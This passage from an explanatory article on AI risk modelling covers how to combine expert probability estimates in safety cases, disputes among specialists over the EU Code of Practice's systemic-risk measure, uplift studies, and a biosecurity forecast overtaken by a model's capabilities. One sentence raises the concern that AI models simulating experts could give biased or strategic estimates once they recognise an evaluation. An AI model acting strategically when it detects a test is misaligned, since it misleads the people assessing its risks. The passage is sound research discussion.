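A more cautious rule, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1, holds however the claims are related. It also requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each claim, so independence isn't the main difficulty. When confidence is lower, the relationship between the claims matters more. Seven claims at 95 percent each give 70 percent if they are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 65 percent, if they never fail together, to 95 percent, if they always do. The monitoring, the revision and the shutdown may depend on the same budget and staff, so some of their failures would probably coincide.

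Elicited probabilities are rarely precise enough for this. If the right value for each claim were 97 percent instead of 99.3, the overall figure would fall from 95 to 81 percent, and few people can distinguish 97 percent from 99.3. Checking an expert's precision against a track record would be slow. Showing with 95 percent confidence that claims the expert rates at 99.3 percent are that reliable would require following up about 410 of them and finding every one true. The simulated panel's estimates varied by several points between runs, and here an error of two points per claim is too large.

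Barrett and colleagues point out that this calculation perversely favours careless arguments. Each uncertain claim lowers the total, so an argument that spells out its assumptions scores worse than one that leaves them unstated. They suggest looking for separate lines of evidence for the same claim, so that if one fails, the others can still support it. Another option is to claim less. Instead of arguing that there is no unacceptable risk, a developer might argue with more confidence that the probability of damage above some amount is no more than 2 percent. The elicited probability then becomes part of the claim, and someone still has to justify it.

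### What the specialists still dispute

Measure 3.3 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers the modelling of systemic risks, has made these questions practical for providers of the most advanced models. The four kinds of systemic risk are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the measure calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and specialists have no consensus on what they are. So a provider that wants to comply has no agreed standard for how many experts to ask or how to check their answers.

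Jackson and colleagues base their report partly on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants disagreed about who should supply the probabilities. People who know both AI and the field in which the harm would occur give the most credible answers, but there are very few of them. Skilled general forecasters are easier to find, but some participants doubted that they could judge something as technical as one stage of a cyberattack. Some participants worried about using AI models to simulate experts because so little evidence supports the practice, while others were keen to test it because human experts are scarce. Jackson and colleagues add that this approach may be circular, since the models making the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. As models get better at recognising an evaluation, their estimates might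 become biased or even strategic.

The participants were also divided on how detailed a risk model should be. Several doubted that more detail is worthwhile while there is so little data, because it can make a guess look like a measurement. The participants came closer to agreement on using several rough models side by side. Two models may give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the same safeguard first. The ranking is enough for choosing between safeguards, but deciding whether a risk is below a legal limit requires the figure itself.

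Validation was the hardest problem, and the workshop didn't solve it. The catastrophes have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them, so there are no outcomes to compare with the estimates. Varying each input, as with the shuttle's test plan, shows which estimates matter most, but not whether they are right.

Uplift studies offer a better check because they come much closer to the disputed step than a benchmark does. Researchers give some people an AI model and measure how much more they achieve at a task than people without one. If the pilot's experts had predicted the result of such a study on novice hackers, the result would have favoured Group A's view or Group B's. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for uplift studies in advance. That would give the field something like seed questions, which researchers could also put to simulated panels. However, the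 studies are expensive, and each applies to a particular model, which newer ones soon overtake.

### A forecast that came due early

Experts can already compare one forecast about an AI capability test with a clear result. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

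Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. AI could probably also already give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, a second capability on the list.

The mistake about timing affects the other estimates. The 0.3 percent came from people who mostly thought the capability was at least five years away. They estimated that the risk would be about five times as high if the capability existed, so the lower figure was out of date almost as soon as they gave it. But they thought safeguards could undo most of such an increase. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their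 models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

One missed date is weak evidence about how well experts forecast AI. All 68 people answered the same question, so their answers tell us much less than 68 separate tests would, and the general forecasters did no better than the specialists. Still, the error was large and in the dangerous direction.

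The link from the test to the epidemic remains unchecked, and waiting to see whether such an epidemic occurs will not settle it soon. A year without one is 99.7 percent likely if the annual risk is 0.3 percent and 98.5 percent likely if it is 1.5 percent. By Bayes' rule, it would take about 190 consecutive years without one to shift the odds between the two risk estimates by a factor of ten.
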